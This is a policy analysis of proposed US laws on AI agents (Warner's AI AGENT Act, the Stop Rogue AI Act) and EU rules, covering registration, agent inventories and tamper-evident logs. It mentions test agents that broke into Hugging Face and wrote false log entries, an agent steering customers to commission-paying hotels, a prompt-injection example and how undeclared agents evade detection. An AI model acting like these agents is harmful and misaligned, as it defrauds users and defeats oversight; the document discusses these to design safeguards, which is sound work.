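Registration probably wouldn't have helped. Hadfield's register is for agents in markets, and these agents weren't supposed to act outside a test. A duty to check registrations wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or WorkOS, since neither company agreed to deal with the agent that broke in. Registering every instance would have created tens of thousands of entries for this one test, with nothing in them to distinguish the 700 attackers from the rest.

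Her separate register for frontier models comes closer, since developers would tell the government about a model's risks in confidence. If developers had to register a model only before releasing it, OpenAI would never have had to register this one. A rule that began with training or internal use would have covered it, though nobody would have learned from an entry made in June what the agents would do in July.

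A narrower measure would not have prevented the break-in, but it might have let Hugging Face learn who was behind it several days sooner. Developers would have to tell an authority when they ran hacking tests with the usual safeguards turned off, and name someone to contact. On 16 July, the authority would then have had a short list of companies to call, and those companies could have searched their own logs for Hugging Face's stolen credentials that afternoon.

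## The AI AGENT Act: registration with the US Federal Trade Commission

The AI AGENT Act would require providers of AI agents that work for customers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it on the day OpenAI said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own, but those agents weren't working for any customer. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) points out that, unlike other recent AI bills in Congress, this one is organised around agents and the platforms they deal with.

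Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June. Its stated aim is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026) raises the concern that a dominant platform could admit its own agent and keep out everyone else's. The bill would give people the right to send an agent of their choice, and registration is a secondary measure meant to make that safe for users and platforms.

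Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsors and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is still pending there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The introduced bill has the same title and length as the draft, and the firm describes the same main parts, but smaller provisions may have changed. The draft put one deadline, of 14 days, in brackets, which usually means the number isn't settled.

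### A right to bring your own agent

The draft covers "custodial user agents". These are programs that have a user's express, revocable permission to deal with a large online platform within set limits. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It can be a shop, a social network, a finance app or an AI service, so a popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents.

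These platforms would have to maintain an interface through which an agent could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as its user. A platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competitors an equivalent connection. Platforms could charge agents that heavily use the interface, in proportion to the cost and risk. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives an example of heavy use, an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

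The approach has worked before with telephones. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Goodman traces it to a 1968 ruling that made US telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices, and to a 1996 law that let people keep their number when they switched carriers. Goodman also notes that the European Union has found it hard to enforce similar rules against Apple and Meta. Warner proposed a version for social media in 2019, but Congress never passed it.

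### What a provider has to do

The provider registers, rather than each agent or instance, so the travel firm would need only one entry, however many copies of its agent it started. This avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as one agent, but losing the registration would affect every agent the firm runs.

The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires a provider to register before its agent uses a platform's interface, but it doesn't require the evaluation to come first. On a literal reading, the travel firm could start taking bookings the day after it attests, and its registration might not be checked for almost six months.

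The draft also sets no consequence for a failed evaluation. It lets the FTC deregister a provider for breaking its duties, but lists no grounds for refusing to register one. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), however, promises a system quick enough to "approve innovative user services", which sounds more like licensing than registration. The FTC's rules would probably determine which of the two the system became.

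A registered agent would owe its user a set of duties resembling those of a lawyer or a trustee. It would have to:

- protect the user's data, and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing foreseeable harm
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep records of what it does
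- get specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent

Users couldn't sign these duties away, even by accepting a contract that said so.

A provider could also seek certification from an independent body that the FTC recognises. Certification would create a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, so the FTC would have to treat the firm as complying unless evidence showed otherwise. This would reassure an honest startup, but it would make a lax certifier quite harmful. The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A certifier that earned a third of its income from each of three platforms would still qualify, as would one funded entirely by fees from the firms it assessed. TRUSTe's record with privacy certificates suggests that lax certification is a real danger.

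The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating a fine. If the travel firm leaked the passport details of 3,000 customers, a penalty of just $100 per violation would come to $300,000. A fine of that size could easily ruin a two-person firm. A platform with 50 million customers would face a far larger fine for a fault that affected all of them.

### The Lisbon trip, from registration to revocation

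Suppose the travel firm starts selling in the United States, and a customer in Boston wants four days in Lisbon for under $1,000. The firm has registered and attested that its agent meets the duties. The customer designates the agent on a large booking site and lets it spend up to $1,000, but not change the account's password. Within 180 days of enactment, the FTC must write rules that would let the site verify that the request is genuine.

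That night the agent books a hotel for $396 through the site's interface and records the payment. Before it can ask another company's agent to find a train, it needs the customer's express permission, and the other agent would have to accept the same duties. Getting permission might mean waking the customer, but the rule would create a clear record of who passed authority to whom. The firm's own sub-agents probably don't need this permission, so the rule wouldn't have prevented the double hotel booking.

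After the trip, the customer revokes the agent's authority. The FTC's rules would have to provide an easy way to do this and to notify the booking site promptly. The revocation affects only this customer, so the firm continues to serve others.

A few months later, the FTC finds that the firm has been steering customers to expensive hotels that pay it commission. Warner's office accepts affiliate links as long as the agent doesn't put the customer's interests second, but this agent did. The FTC deregisters the firm, which loses its right to use the interface of any large platform.

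So three different parties can end an agent's access, with different consequences.

| Who acts | Grounds in the draft | What the agent loses | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Any reason | Access to that user's account | Nothing |
| Platform | No registration, repeated fraud or malicious activity, or failure to meet security standards | Access to that platform | For a security denial: get reasons, have 14 days to fix the problem, and appeal to the FTC |
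| FTC | Breach of the duties | The right to use any large platform's interface | Whatever the FTC's procedure allows |

It's unclear how serious a breach has to be before the FTC can deregister a provider. One clause lets the FTC deregister a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, which suggests that one violation is enough. Another attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form a "pattern or practice". Warner's office refers to repeat violations, which would be a more sensible standard for software that makes occasional mistakes.

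The draft also protects a provider better against a platform than against the FTC. It sets out reasons, deadlines and an appeal when a platform refuses an agent for security reasons, but leaves the deregistration procedure entirely to the FTC. Goodman thinks the registration requirement may assume too much independence on the FTC's part. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, including the FTC's commissioners. A president could therefore press the FTC to deregister a company that had annoyed the White House. Writing the right to a hearing into the law would reduce this risk but not remove it.

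The deregistered firm could stay in business. It could still book rooms directly with a Lisbon guesthouse, because the guesthouse's website has fewer than 50 million American customers. Large platforms could also keep dealing with it. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that the FTC couldn't bar platforms from using providers that fail its standards. The draft supports this reading, since it says that a platform "may", rather than must, shut out an unregistered provider's agent. Under Hadfield's proposal, by contrast, a business that failed to check the registration would risk a penalty.

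This weakness probably matters little for most platforms, which have their own reasons to keep out suspicious software, but it matters more where a platform earns money from a dishonest agent's purchases. The draft also doesn't require the register to be public, so a guesthouse owner looking for someone to sue might not be able to search it.

### Records that the user can erase

An agent would have to keep "real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request, except for any records the user had already told it to delete. Nobody would have to monitor the records as they came in. The draft sets no minimum retention period and doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident, but it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to find or write standards for auditable records.

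Deleting records protects the customer better than the independent adjudicator in Chan and colleagues' visibility proposal, because nobody can steal or demand a deleted record.

But one person's record can be evidence about someone else's loss. A customer who had the agent reserve six rooms for a wedding party and never paid could tell it to erase the instructions. The booking site would still have the reservation, and perhaps a card number, but not the request that would show whether the customer or the agent made the mistake.

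Innocent customers could weaken an investigation too. Someone who got a refund for a second hotel room might delete the record, leaving the firm with less evidence of the fault when it affects the next customer. If a few people in every hundred deleted their records more or less at random, the firm could still spot a common problem. Fraud would be harder to spot, because the people with the most to hide are the most likely to delete their records.

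The draft already has a complaints procedure. To preserve more evidence while keeping most of the privacy, Congress could add a rule that freezes the relevant records once someone files a complaint. Users could still delete records before then, so delaying deletion by perhaps 30 days might also be worthwhile. A thief could still steal the records during the delay, but the risk would not last for years.

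### When the provider is also the user

The draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. Someone who uses open-source scaffolding to run an agent that reorders their groceries would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent could use a large shop's interface.

Registration could benefit hobbyists, because the right to send an agent covers only agents from providers that comply with the registration rules. Without it, a person with a homemade agent might have no right to use the interface at all. Most of the duties would also be easy for hobbyists to meet. They are unlikely to sell their own shopping data to advertisers, and a fault in the agent would usually affect one user, so it would count as one violation.

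The paperwork is a bigger problem. The draft has no exemption or simpler procedure for hobbyists. The FTC could create an easy form for self-attestation, but it would still have to evaluate every registration. If 50,000 hobbyists registered at once, spending an hour on each would occupy about 50 people for the full 180 days, and many of the agents would have changed before anyone looked at them. Platforms might also write security standards that only a company can meet. The draft allows only standards that are reasonably necessary to address a threat, but a hobbyist who thought a standard failed that test would have to appeal to the FTC, even if the agent only ordered groceries.

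According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill assumes that consumers will get their agents from other companies, so its drafters may not have thought much about people who make their own. A better rule would let hobbyists register with a short form and require an evaluation only after a complaint. It should also keep their names and addresses off any public list, since almost nobody would benefit from seeing them in the way that the travel firm's customers benefit from seeing its address.

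### Telling a disloyal agent from a mistaken one

Goodman's main objection to the June draft is that it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. She thinks the bill needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to cut the agent off, and better security than is available now. She also argues that when several agents work together, investigators often can't trace a bad result to the one responsible.

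She seems too pessimistic about cutting an agent off. The booking site can stop accepting the agent's credentials whether or not the agent cooperates, as websites already do when someone disconnects an app from their account. It's harder to undo what the agent has already done, such as paying for a non-refundable room.

Goodman's stronger point is that a record may not show why an agent made a choice. Suppose the agent passes over a $380 hotel and books a similar one at $420 that pays the firm a commission. It may have favoured the commission, or it may have guessed that the customer wanted to be near the river. The record would show the payment, which is all that the draft clearly requires, but even the agent's written reasoning might not reveal its motive. Goodman adds that people's preferences are often mixed or unstated, so an honest mistake about what someone wants can look like self-dealing.

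However, an auditor doesn't always need to know why an agent made a particular choice. A certifier could send the travel agent 1,000 invented requests, first with the commissions and then without them, and see whether its choices changed. This wouldn't prove that the Boston customer's agent was disloyal that night, but it could show that the product was biased. The draft requires certifiers to carry out periodic assessments and the FTC to check compliance regularly, but it doesn't require either to run such a test. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

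Goodman doesn't think the missing technology rules out the Act, because a law can push companies to develop it if the government has enough expertise. The draft relies on NIST for that expertise, but platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, 60 days before NIST's deadline for naming the standards. The rest of the Act would take effect within a year, even if the FTC hadn't finished its regulations.

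### Who pays for the wrong hotel?

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than they expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider would bear the loss, or when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract. Existing rules on unauthorised card payments help somewhat, but the user did in a sense authorise this payment.

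The bill partly addresses this problem in two ways. First, an agent that overspends may have breached its duty to act prudently or to follow its user's reasonable expectations, which gives the FTC a standard to apply. But the draft doesn't give the user or the hotel a right to sue over a breach. Second, a working group of nine federal bodies would develop proposals on agents that act because of fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. Its task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, so the customer with the expensive hotel room isn't clearly included. The group also has no deadline for its proposals.

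Registration wouldn't stop "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. For example, a dishonest hotel could put invisible text in its listing telling agents to pay a large deposit immediately. Registration wouldn't prevent the payment, because the AI travel agent would be genuine, registered and acting for a real customer.

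The draft does require agents to take reasonable care of users' data and lets platforms set security standards. A platform could shut out an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud, although several customers might have lost money by then. But the bill's new duties fall on agents and platforms, not on the hotel that wrote the hidden text. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects disputes over ordinary marketing, since a hotel may fairly write its listing to appeal to agents. A ban on hidden instructions would be easier to enforce than a general ban on influencing agents, but it would not cover less obvious tricks. The firm also asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform.

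### Agents the bill leaves out

Most kinds of agent wouldn't have to register. An agent that deals only with small websites would be exempt, as would one that a company uses internally to screen job applicants or write software. The bill wouldn't have covered the agents in the July incident either, since no user had authorised them to deal with a platform. His separate Secure AI Development Act would create a public register of frontier models, but only those already in commerce.

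Other laws can still apply. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies' liability under consumer-protection law covers what their autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not cover as much. The FTC might therefore act against a travel firm whose agent deceived customers, even if the firm never had to register.

The bill's most important gap concerns agents that operate a website through the customer's own browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address them, because it was written for agents that connect through a separate channel. Perplexity's Comet, the subject of Amazon's lawsuit, is a browser agent. The bill would give Perplexity a separate channel to Amazon, with a right to fair terms, but Perplexity would have to register and accept the bill's duties to use it. A provider that disliked those duties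 could keep its agent in the browser, where it looks like a customer, for as long as the platforms and the courts allowed it.

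## The Stop Rogue AI Act: inventories and tamper-evident logs

The Stop Rogue AI Act is a House bill meant to help organisations find and control the AI agents on their own networks. Unlike Warner's bill, which deals with agents that people send out to shops and other platforms, it deals with agents already inside a hospital, company or government office. NIST, the US standards agency, would write standards for finding these agents, checking who is behind them, monitoring them and cutting them off. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would be expected to apply them.

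Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill. Accounts differ on when they introduced it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported that they were introducing it on 3 September 2026. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives 9 September, and Lawler's release, carried by Targeted News Service, gives 15 September. The 9th is probably right, because Gottheimer's office announced the introduction that day, whereas Axios was previewing a bill it had seen early. Neither Axios nor Gottheimer's office gives a bill number.

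The bill was still a proposal in December 2026 and, like Warner's, will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it. Passage looks unlikely. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Gottheimer had tried another route in June, with an amendment to the annual defence bill. That was a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so he already had the idea when the break-in gave him a better example. The earlier route had an advantage because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, while the new bill has to pass on its own. According to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*, the House Rules Committee allowed more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others. It's unclear whether Gottheimer's was among those allowed, or whether the House adopted it. The House passed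 the defence bill in July, but the Senate still had its own version to consider. ASA, a trade association, expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections, according to its bulletin *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. So even a successful amendment would not have been law when Gottheimer introduced his bill.

### A private list of agents

Suppose a federal agency hires the two-person travel firm to book its employees' trips. Under the standards, the agency would keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" on its systems, as Axios quotes the bill. The entry for the travel agent might give its version, the firm that runs it, the calendars and payment card it can use, and the official who approved it. Other software can read the inventory, so the payment system could immediately refuse an unlisted agent that tried to use the card.

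Under this bill, no authority would test AI agents, issue anything to them or keep a list of all of them. The inventory is more like a company's record of who has keys to the building than a driver's licence, which a state issues after a test and the police can ask to see. Gottheimer therefore overstates the bill when he says, as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country".

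It also does a different job from Hadfield's public register.

| | An organisation's inventory | A public register |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | Each organisation, for its own systems | A government authority |
| What it should contain | Every agent found there, wanted or not | Agents that someone has registered |
| Who can read it | The organisation's staff, and perhaps auditors | Anyone |
| Main use | Finding an agent and cutting off its access | Finding the person or business responsible |
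| Who can stop the agent | The organisation, on its own systems | The authority, by revoking the entry |

The agency's inventory wouldn't help the guesthouse owner with six unpaid rooms, because the owner couldn't see it. But the agency can search its own network for undeclared agents, which the keeper of a public register can't do. The inventory and a public register would work better together, because an agency that found an unfamiliar agent could look up its registration to learn who is responsible for it.

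The bill also leaves the decision to stop an agent with the organisation. Axios also mentions a July bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous.

### Finding agents that nobody declared

According to Gottheimer's office, agents can get into an organisation when employees start them, when other companies build them into their software, or when vendors deploy them. Purchase records will reveal some. Scans of employees' computers can find well-known programs such as OpenClaw, and network records can show which computers contact an AI company.

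Each method misses some agents. Network records often can't distinguish an agent from an ordinary chatbot made by the same company, and an agent that runs on a model stored on someone's laptop may not contact an AI company at all. An agent is hardest to detect when an employee gives it their own login, because the agency's systems then treat it as the employee. Software might flag 300 files opened in a minute at 3 a.m., but an agent that worked at a normal pace during office hours could easily go undetected. Searching more thoroughly for agents also means monitoring staff more closely.

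Making agents easy to declare would probably help more. Many employees would get a separate login for an agent, with limited permissions, if it took five minutes, but they would keep using their own logins if approval took six weeks.

Much also depends on how an agent is defined. IANS describes agents as systems that perform tasks, make decisions and interact with computer systems with limited human involvement, which could include a program that schedules meetings or sorts email. If each of an agency's 2,000 employees used five such programs, the inventory would have 10,000 entries, and the travel agent with access to a payment card would be only one of them. NIST could avoid this by basing the entries on what an agent can do. Any agent that can spend money, change records or send data outside the agency could get a full entry, while a single line could cover everyone's meeting scheduler.

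Short-lived sub-agents create a similar problem. If the travel agent starts 50 copies of itself for each of 20 jobs a day, a complete inventory would gain 1,000 entries daily, nearly all for software that stopped running within minutes. A more sensible inventory would list the main agent, the number of copies it may start and the permissions it may give them, and leave the individual copies to the log. This wouldn't work as well for a sub-agent on another company's servers, because the agency's log could show what its own agent asked for and what came back, but not what happened in between.

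### Proving who built an agent

The standards would also cover how to verify who built and operates each agent. Gottheimer's office says this verification should rest on evidence and "not just a vendor's word". Warner's draft is less strict, since it could let a provider start with only its own declaration and be evaluated later.

Digital signatures can supply part of the evidence. A developer can sign a program, much as OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, so that anyone can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The travel firm could sign its agent this way, but the signature would cover only the package the firm put together. Several parties built the agent, including the model's developer and the volunteers who maintain the scaffolding. The model's developer could change the model on its servers the next day without affecting the signature.

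A signature also doesn't show who is running the software now. An employee could download a correctly signed copy of an agent and tell it to forward every invoice to a private email address. To catch that, the agency needs both a second credential that identifies the operator and a record of what the operator is allowed to do.

Some of the bill's supporters sell products in this area. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, GoDaddy sells internet domain names, and Infoblox sells services for managing and securing the domain-name system, the directory computers use to find one another online. In the sponsors' release, Infoblox's chief legal officer praises the bill for promoting open standards built on infrastructure such as that system. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI also back the bill.

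Infoblox and GoDaddy are promoting two such standards. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* describes DNS-AID, which helps agents find one another, and the Agent Name Service, one of the private schemes mentioned earlier for proving who owns an agent. Infoblox says the two companies believe that no small group of vendors should control how agents are named or verified. A rule that gave every agent a domain-based name would benefit companies that sell or manage domain names, even though an open standard lets competitors in.

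The idea could still be a good one despite the companies' interest in it. The domain-name system already works at enormous scale, and NIST will need advice from people who run it. But NIST shouldn't choose a method early, because Verisign, which operates the ".com" directory, has proposed a different one that uses two new types of directory record. A directory of this kind would also do little about the problem Gottheimer emphasises most, because an employee who is hiding an agent won't publish its name.

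### A log that shows when someone has changed it

Axios describes the logs in the bill as "tamper-proof", which overstates their protection. Whoever controls the computer that stores a log can usually alter it, but a tamper-evident log lets other people detect the alteration.

The usual method relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces codes usually written as 64 characters, but the example below uses invented four-character codes to keep it short.

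| Entry | What the agent did | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received an instruction to book a hotel for up to $450 | None | 5d2a |
| 2 | Paid Hotel A $490 | 5d2a | b81f |
| 3 | Told the employee that the room was booked | b81f | 3c97 |

The program calculates each entry's hash from the action and the previous hash, so every entry depends on all the earlier ones. The agent has overspent by $40, and before an audit, one of the firm's founders changes $490 to $440 in the second entry. The auditor recalculates that entry's hash and gets e046, but the third entry still contains the original hash, b81f. The two don't match, so the auditor knows someone has changed the log. Removing the second entry would also break the chain, because the third entry would no longer follow from the first.

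A more careful founder could repair the chain by putting e046 into the third entry and recalculating that entry's hash, which might now be 92d5. The new log would be consistent, so nobody could tell from the log alone that it wasn't the original.

An outside copy of the last hash solves this. If the firm had sent 3c97 to the agency when the agent finished, the agency could compare it with 92d5 and see that the log had changed. It wouldn't know which entry was false, but it would know not to rely on the log. If it had a copy of each hash, it could find the first one that differed. The agency doesn't need to keep the log itself for this, so it doesn't have to store anyone's travel plans.

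The protection depends on how often the firm sends out its hashes and who receives them. If the firm sends one every hour, a founder can rewrite the log entries made since the last one before the next is sent. If the recipient is a friend of the founders, they can work together to replace an old hash. Sending the hashes every minute to two unconnected organisations would cost very little and make both kinds of tampering much harder.

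The firm could keep a tamper-evident log and still respect the right to erase records in Warner's draft. Removing an entry breaks the chain, so the firm could keep the details of each action in a separate file and put only their hash in the chain. It could then delete the details when a customer asked, and the chain would still pass the check. It should also mix a random number into each hash and delete that number with the details. Otherwise someone could guess the hotel and the price, calculate the hash and see whether it matched.

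The method can't show that the log is complete. If the agent had also paid Hotel B and the software had never recorded it, the three entries would still form a valid chain. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the missing payment would never have had a number. The method also can't detect entries that were false from the start, as some were in the July incident.

The firm could do better by giving the card details to a separate program instead of the agent. The program would log each payment before making it, so the agent couldn't use the card without leaving a record. But this covers only actions that have to go through the program. The agent could still mislead the employee in an email that didn't go through it.

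NIST would also have to decide which actions belong in the log. Logging only "material" actions would save storage and record less personal information, but someone would have to decide beforehand what is material. A payment obviously is, but the earlier double booking happened because a sub-agent didn't reply for five minutes, and few people would have listed a missing reply as a material action.

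### Using government contracts to spread a standard

The bill relies on the government's power as a customer. Gottheimer's office says the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios describes a slightly weaker duty for contractors, reporting that the bill "would push for" those bidding for new contracts to meet the standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, would work to get civilian agencies to apply them.

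The standards can affect people who never deal with the government. A large software company that adds tamper-evident logs for federal customers will often sell the same product to everyone else. Insurers could also ask companies to meet the standards, and a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. But a firm with no federal business would have no direct duty under the Act.

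That group includes many of the organisations the sponsors say they're worried about. Lawler argues against state moratoriums on AI infrastructure, telling IANS that a pause "does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network or a utility system". He is right, but his own bill wouldn't require most hospitals or utilities to make an inventory either.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that the government needs to check whether contractors comply with contract terms. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard. For years it mostly relied on the contractors' own assessments, but in November 2025 it began phasing in a programme that includes outside assessments for some of them. If the new standards require vendors to support their claims about their agents, it would be inconsistent for the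 government to accept without evidence a contractor's claim that it follows those standards.

The cost of outside checks would burden small contractors most. If compliance cost $20,000 a year whatever the size of the contract, that would be 10% of a $200,000 contract but only 0.1% of a $20 million one, so the travel firm might decide not to bid.

Some parts of the bill would be inexpensive for a firm of two people. They know which agents they run, so a spreadsheet could serve as their inventory, and free software can calculate hashes. Real-time monitoring would be harder. The standards would cover the detection of data theft, agents that exceed their limits and prompt injection (hidden instructions in something the agent reads). Software can raise an alert about any of these, but someone has to be available at all hours to respond. The firm would probably have to pay a security company to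 do this, perhaps one that supports the bill.

The government could reduce this cost by letting a small contractor run its agent inside the agency's own monitored system. The agency would watch the agent, write the log and be able to cut off access without waiting for the contractor to respond. In return, the contractor would have to let the agency see how its agent behaved, and might need a separate version for each federal customer. That trade seems reasonable for an agent that spends public money.

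### NIST has already started

NIST began working on agents before Gottheimer introduced his bill. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Moves to Set Rules for AI That Acts on Its Own* (2026). The initiative belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST unit that replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. NIST asked the public to submit information by 9 March about threats to agents, possible safeguards and ways to measure risk. It also planned meetings in April about obstacles to adopting AI in particular industries.

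In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper seeking comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their access, and how agents could keep records that others can verify. The paper covers similar questions to the House bill but doesn't set a standard. The initiative also prioritises making agents from different companies work together, which would help an agency whose inventory covers products from a dozen vendors.

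PYMNTS also reports that Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a startup that sells security for agents, criticized the pace. He points out that NIST's general framework for managing AI risk took about two years, during which generative AI began to change business security. The House bill would give NIST one year from enactment. That is little time to write a standard for finding hidden agents, because the methods are still poor, but tamper-evident logs use techniques that are decades old. NIST could publish a logging standard first, and contractors could start using it while the work on discovery continued.

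## Registers and logs already in law: the European Union and China

Both US bills are still waiting for a vote, but the European Union and China already have laws on AI logs and official registers. Legislators didn't write either set of laws for agents. The EU's AI Act ties most duties to a system's purpose, so it places many on an agent that screens job applicants and very few on one that books holidays. China has run its registers since 2022, so it is the better test of whether a government can handle the volume of registrations.

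### What applies now

The AI Act became law in 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which are those for listed uses, such as hiring, lending and education, and AI safety parts in certain products. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed most of them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

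| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Build the system to record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep those records for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Enter the system in an EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | Provider, and any deployer that is a public body | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in effect |

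In the Act, a "provider" is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is a business or public body that uses the system in its work. The two-person travel firm is therefore a provider. High-risk AI in regulated products has until August 2028 to comply.

Registration has two dates because of where it sits in the Act. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Section 5, so it has technically applied since August. However, Section 1 contains the test for what counts as high-risk, so providers have nothing to register until that test applies.

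The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are unfinished, so a company building an agent's log today has no official standard for what to put in it.

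A further concession exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before December 2027 from the new rules until their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same system share the exemption. This suits factory equipment better than agents, which change quickly. Replacing an agent's underlying model would presumably count as a significant change, so a provider that wanted to keep its exemption would have a reason to leave its agent unchanged, even if the agent had known faults.

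### A travel agent and a hiring agent

The travel firm could use the same model and scaffolding for a second product, an agent that reads job applications for employers, ranks the applicants and invites the best ones to an interview. From December 2027, the firm would have very different duties for the two products.

| | Travel agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log | Not required | Required |
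| Keeping the log | Not required | At least six months, by the firm and the employer, for the logs that each controls |
| Check before sale | None | The firm assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration |
| EU database | No entry | One entry for the product |
| Telling people | That they are dealing with an AI | The same, and the employer tells applicants that it is using a high-risk system |

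Booking a trip isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, however much money the agent can spend. If the AI travel agent bought two hotel rooms and no flight, the firm could have no record of how it happened without breaking any logging rule. Other laws may still apply, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists EU rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among those that agent providers face alongside the Act.

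The travel agent does have to tell people that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. It's obvious to a customer who has just bought an AI travel agent, but not to a guesthouse owner who gets an email asking about a late arrival. The agent would have to tell the owner in its first message. The duty covers only direct dealings with people, so the agent doesn't have to identify itself to a booking website that no person is watching. The maximum fine for a small company is the lower of €15 million and 3% of its yearly turnover, which would be €15,000 for a travel firm that took in €500,000 a year.

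The hiring agent is high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Leaving the final decision to a human doesn't necessarily change this. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision.

The hiring agent's log has to cover events that help the firm and the employer notice risks, monitor the agent and identify substantial changes to it. The Act lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For a hiring agent, the firm has to decide what to record. An entry reading "applicant 88 rejected" would be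 of little use to anyone looking for bias unless it also gave a reason they could check, such as "no forklift licence".

Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a harm such as bias in hiring is slow to appear. French law gives people five years to sue over discrimination at work. The Act requires a retention period of at least six months that suits the system's purpose, so a careful employer would keep the logs for longer. But data-protection law discourages companies from keeping personal records they no longer need, and many employers will probably choose the minimum. Neither retention article requires the log to be tamper-evident.

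### What the EU database will hold

The firm would make one entry for the hiring agent, however many copies it ran. The entry would list the firm's name and contact details, the agent's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and its instructions for use. Most of the database will be public, but police and border agencies will register in a closed section.

A rejected applicant could use the database to find out who made the agent, but not which private employers use it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database explain that only public bodies have to register their use of a system, so a private company would not have to register, however many applicants it had. A city council that used the agent would add its own entry, with a link to the entry of the firm that made it. According to the version of the Act's annexes in Statewatch's *Annex II*, the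 council would also have to include a summary of its assessment of the effects on people's rights.

Public bodies also have to check the database, and if they find that a high-risk system isn't registered, they must not use it. This is the closest equivalent in EU law to Hadfield's proposal that counterparties check an agent's registration. It's much easier to carry out, because a council checks a product once before adopting it, while a guesthouse might have to check every agent that asks for a room.

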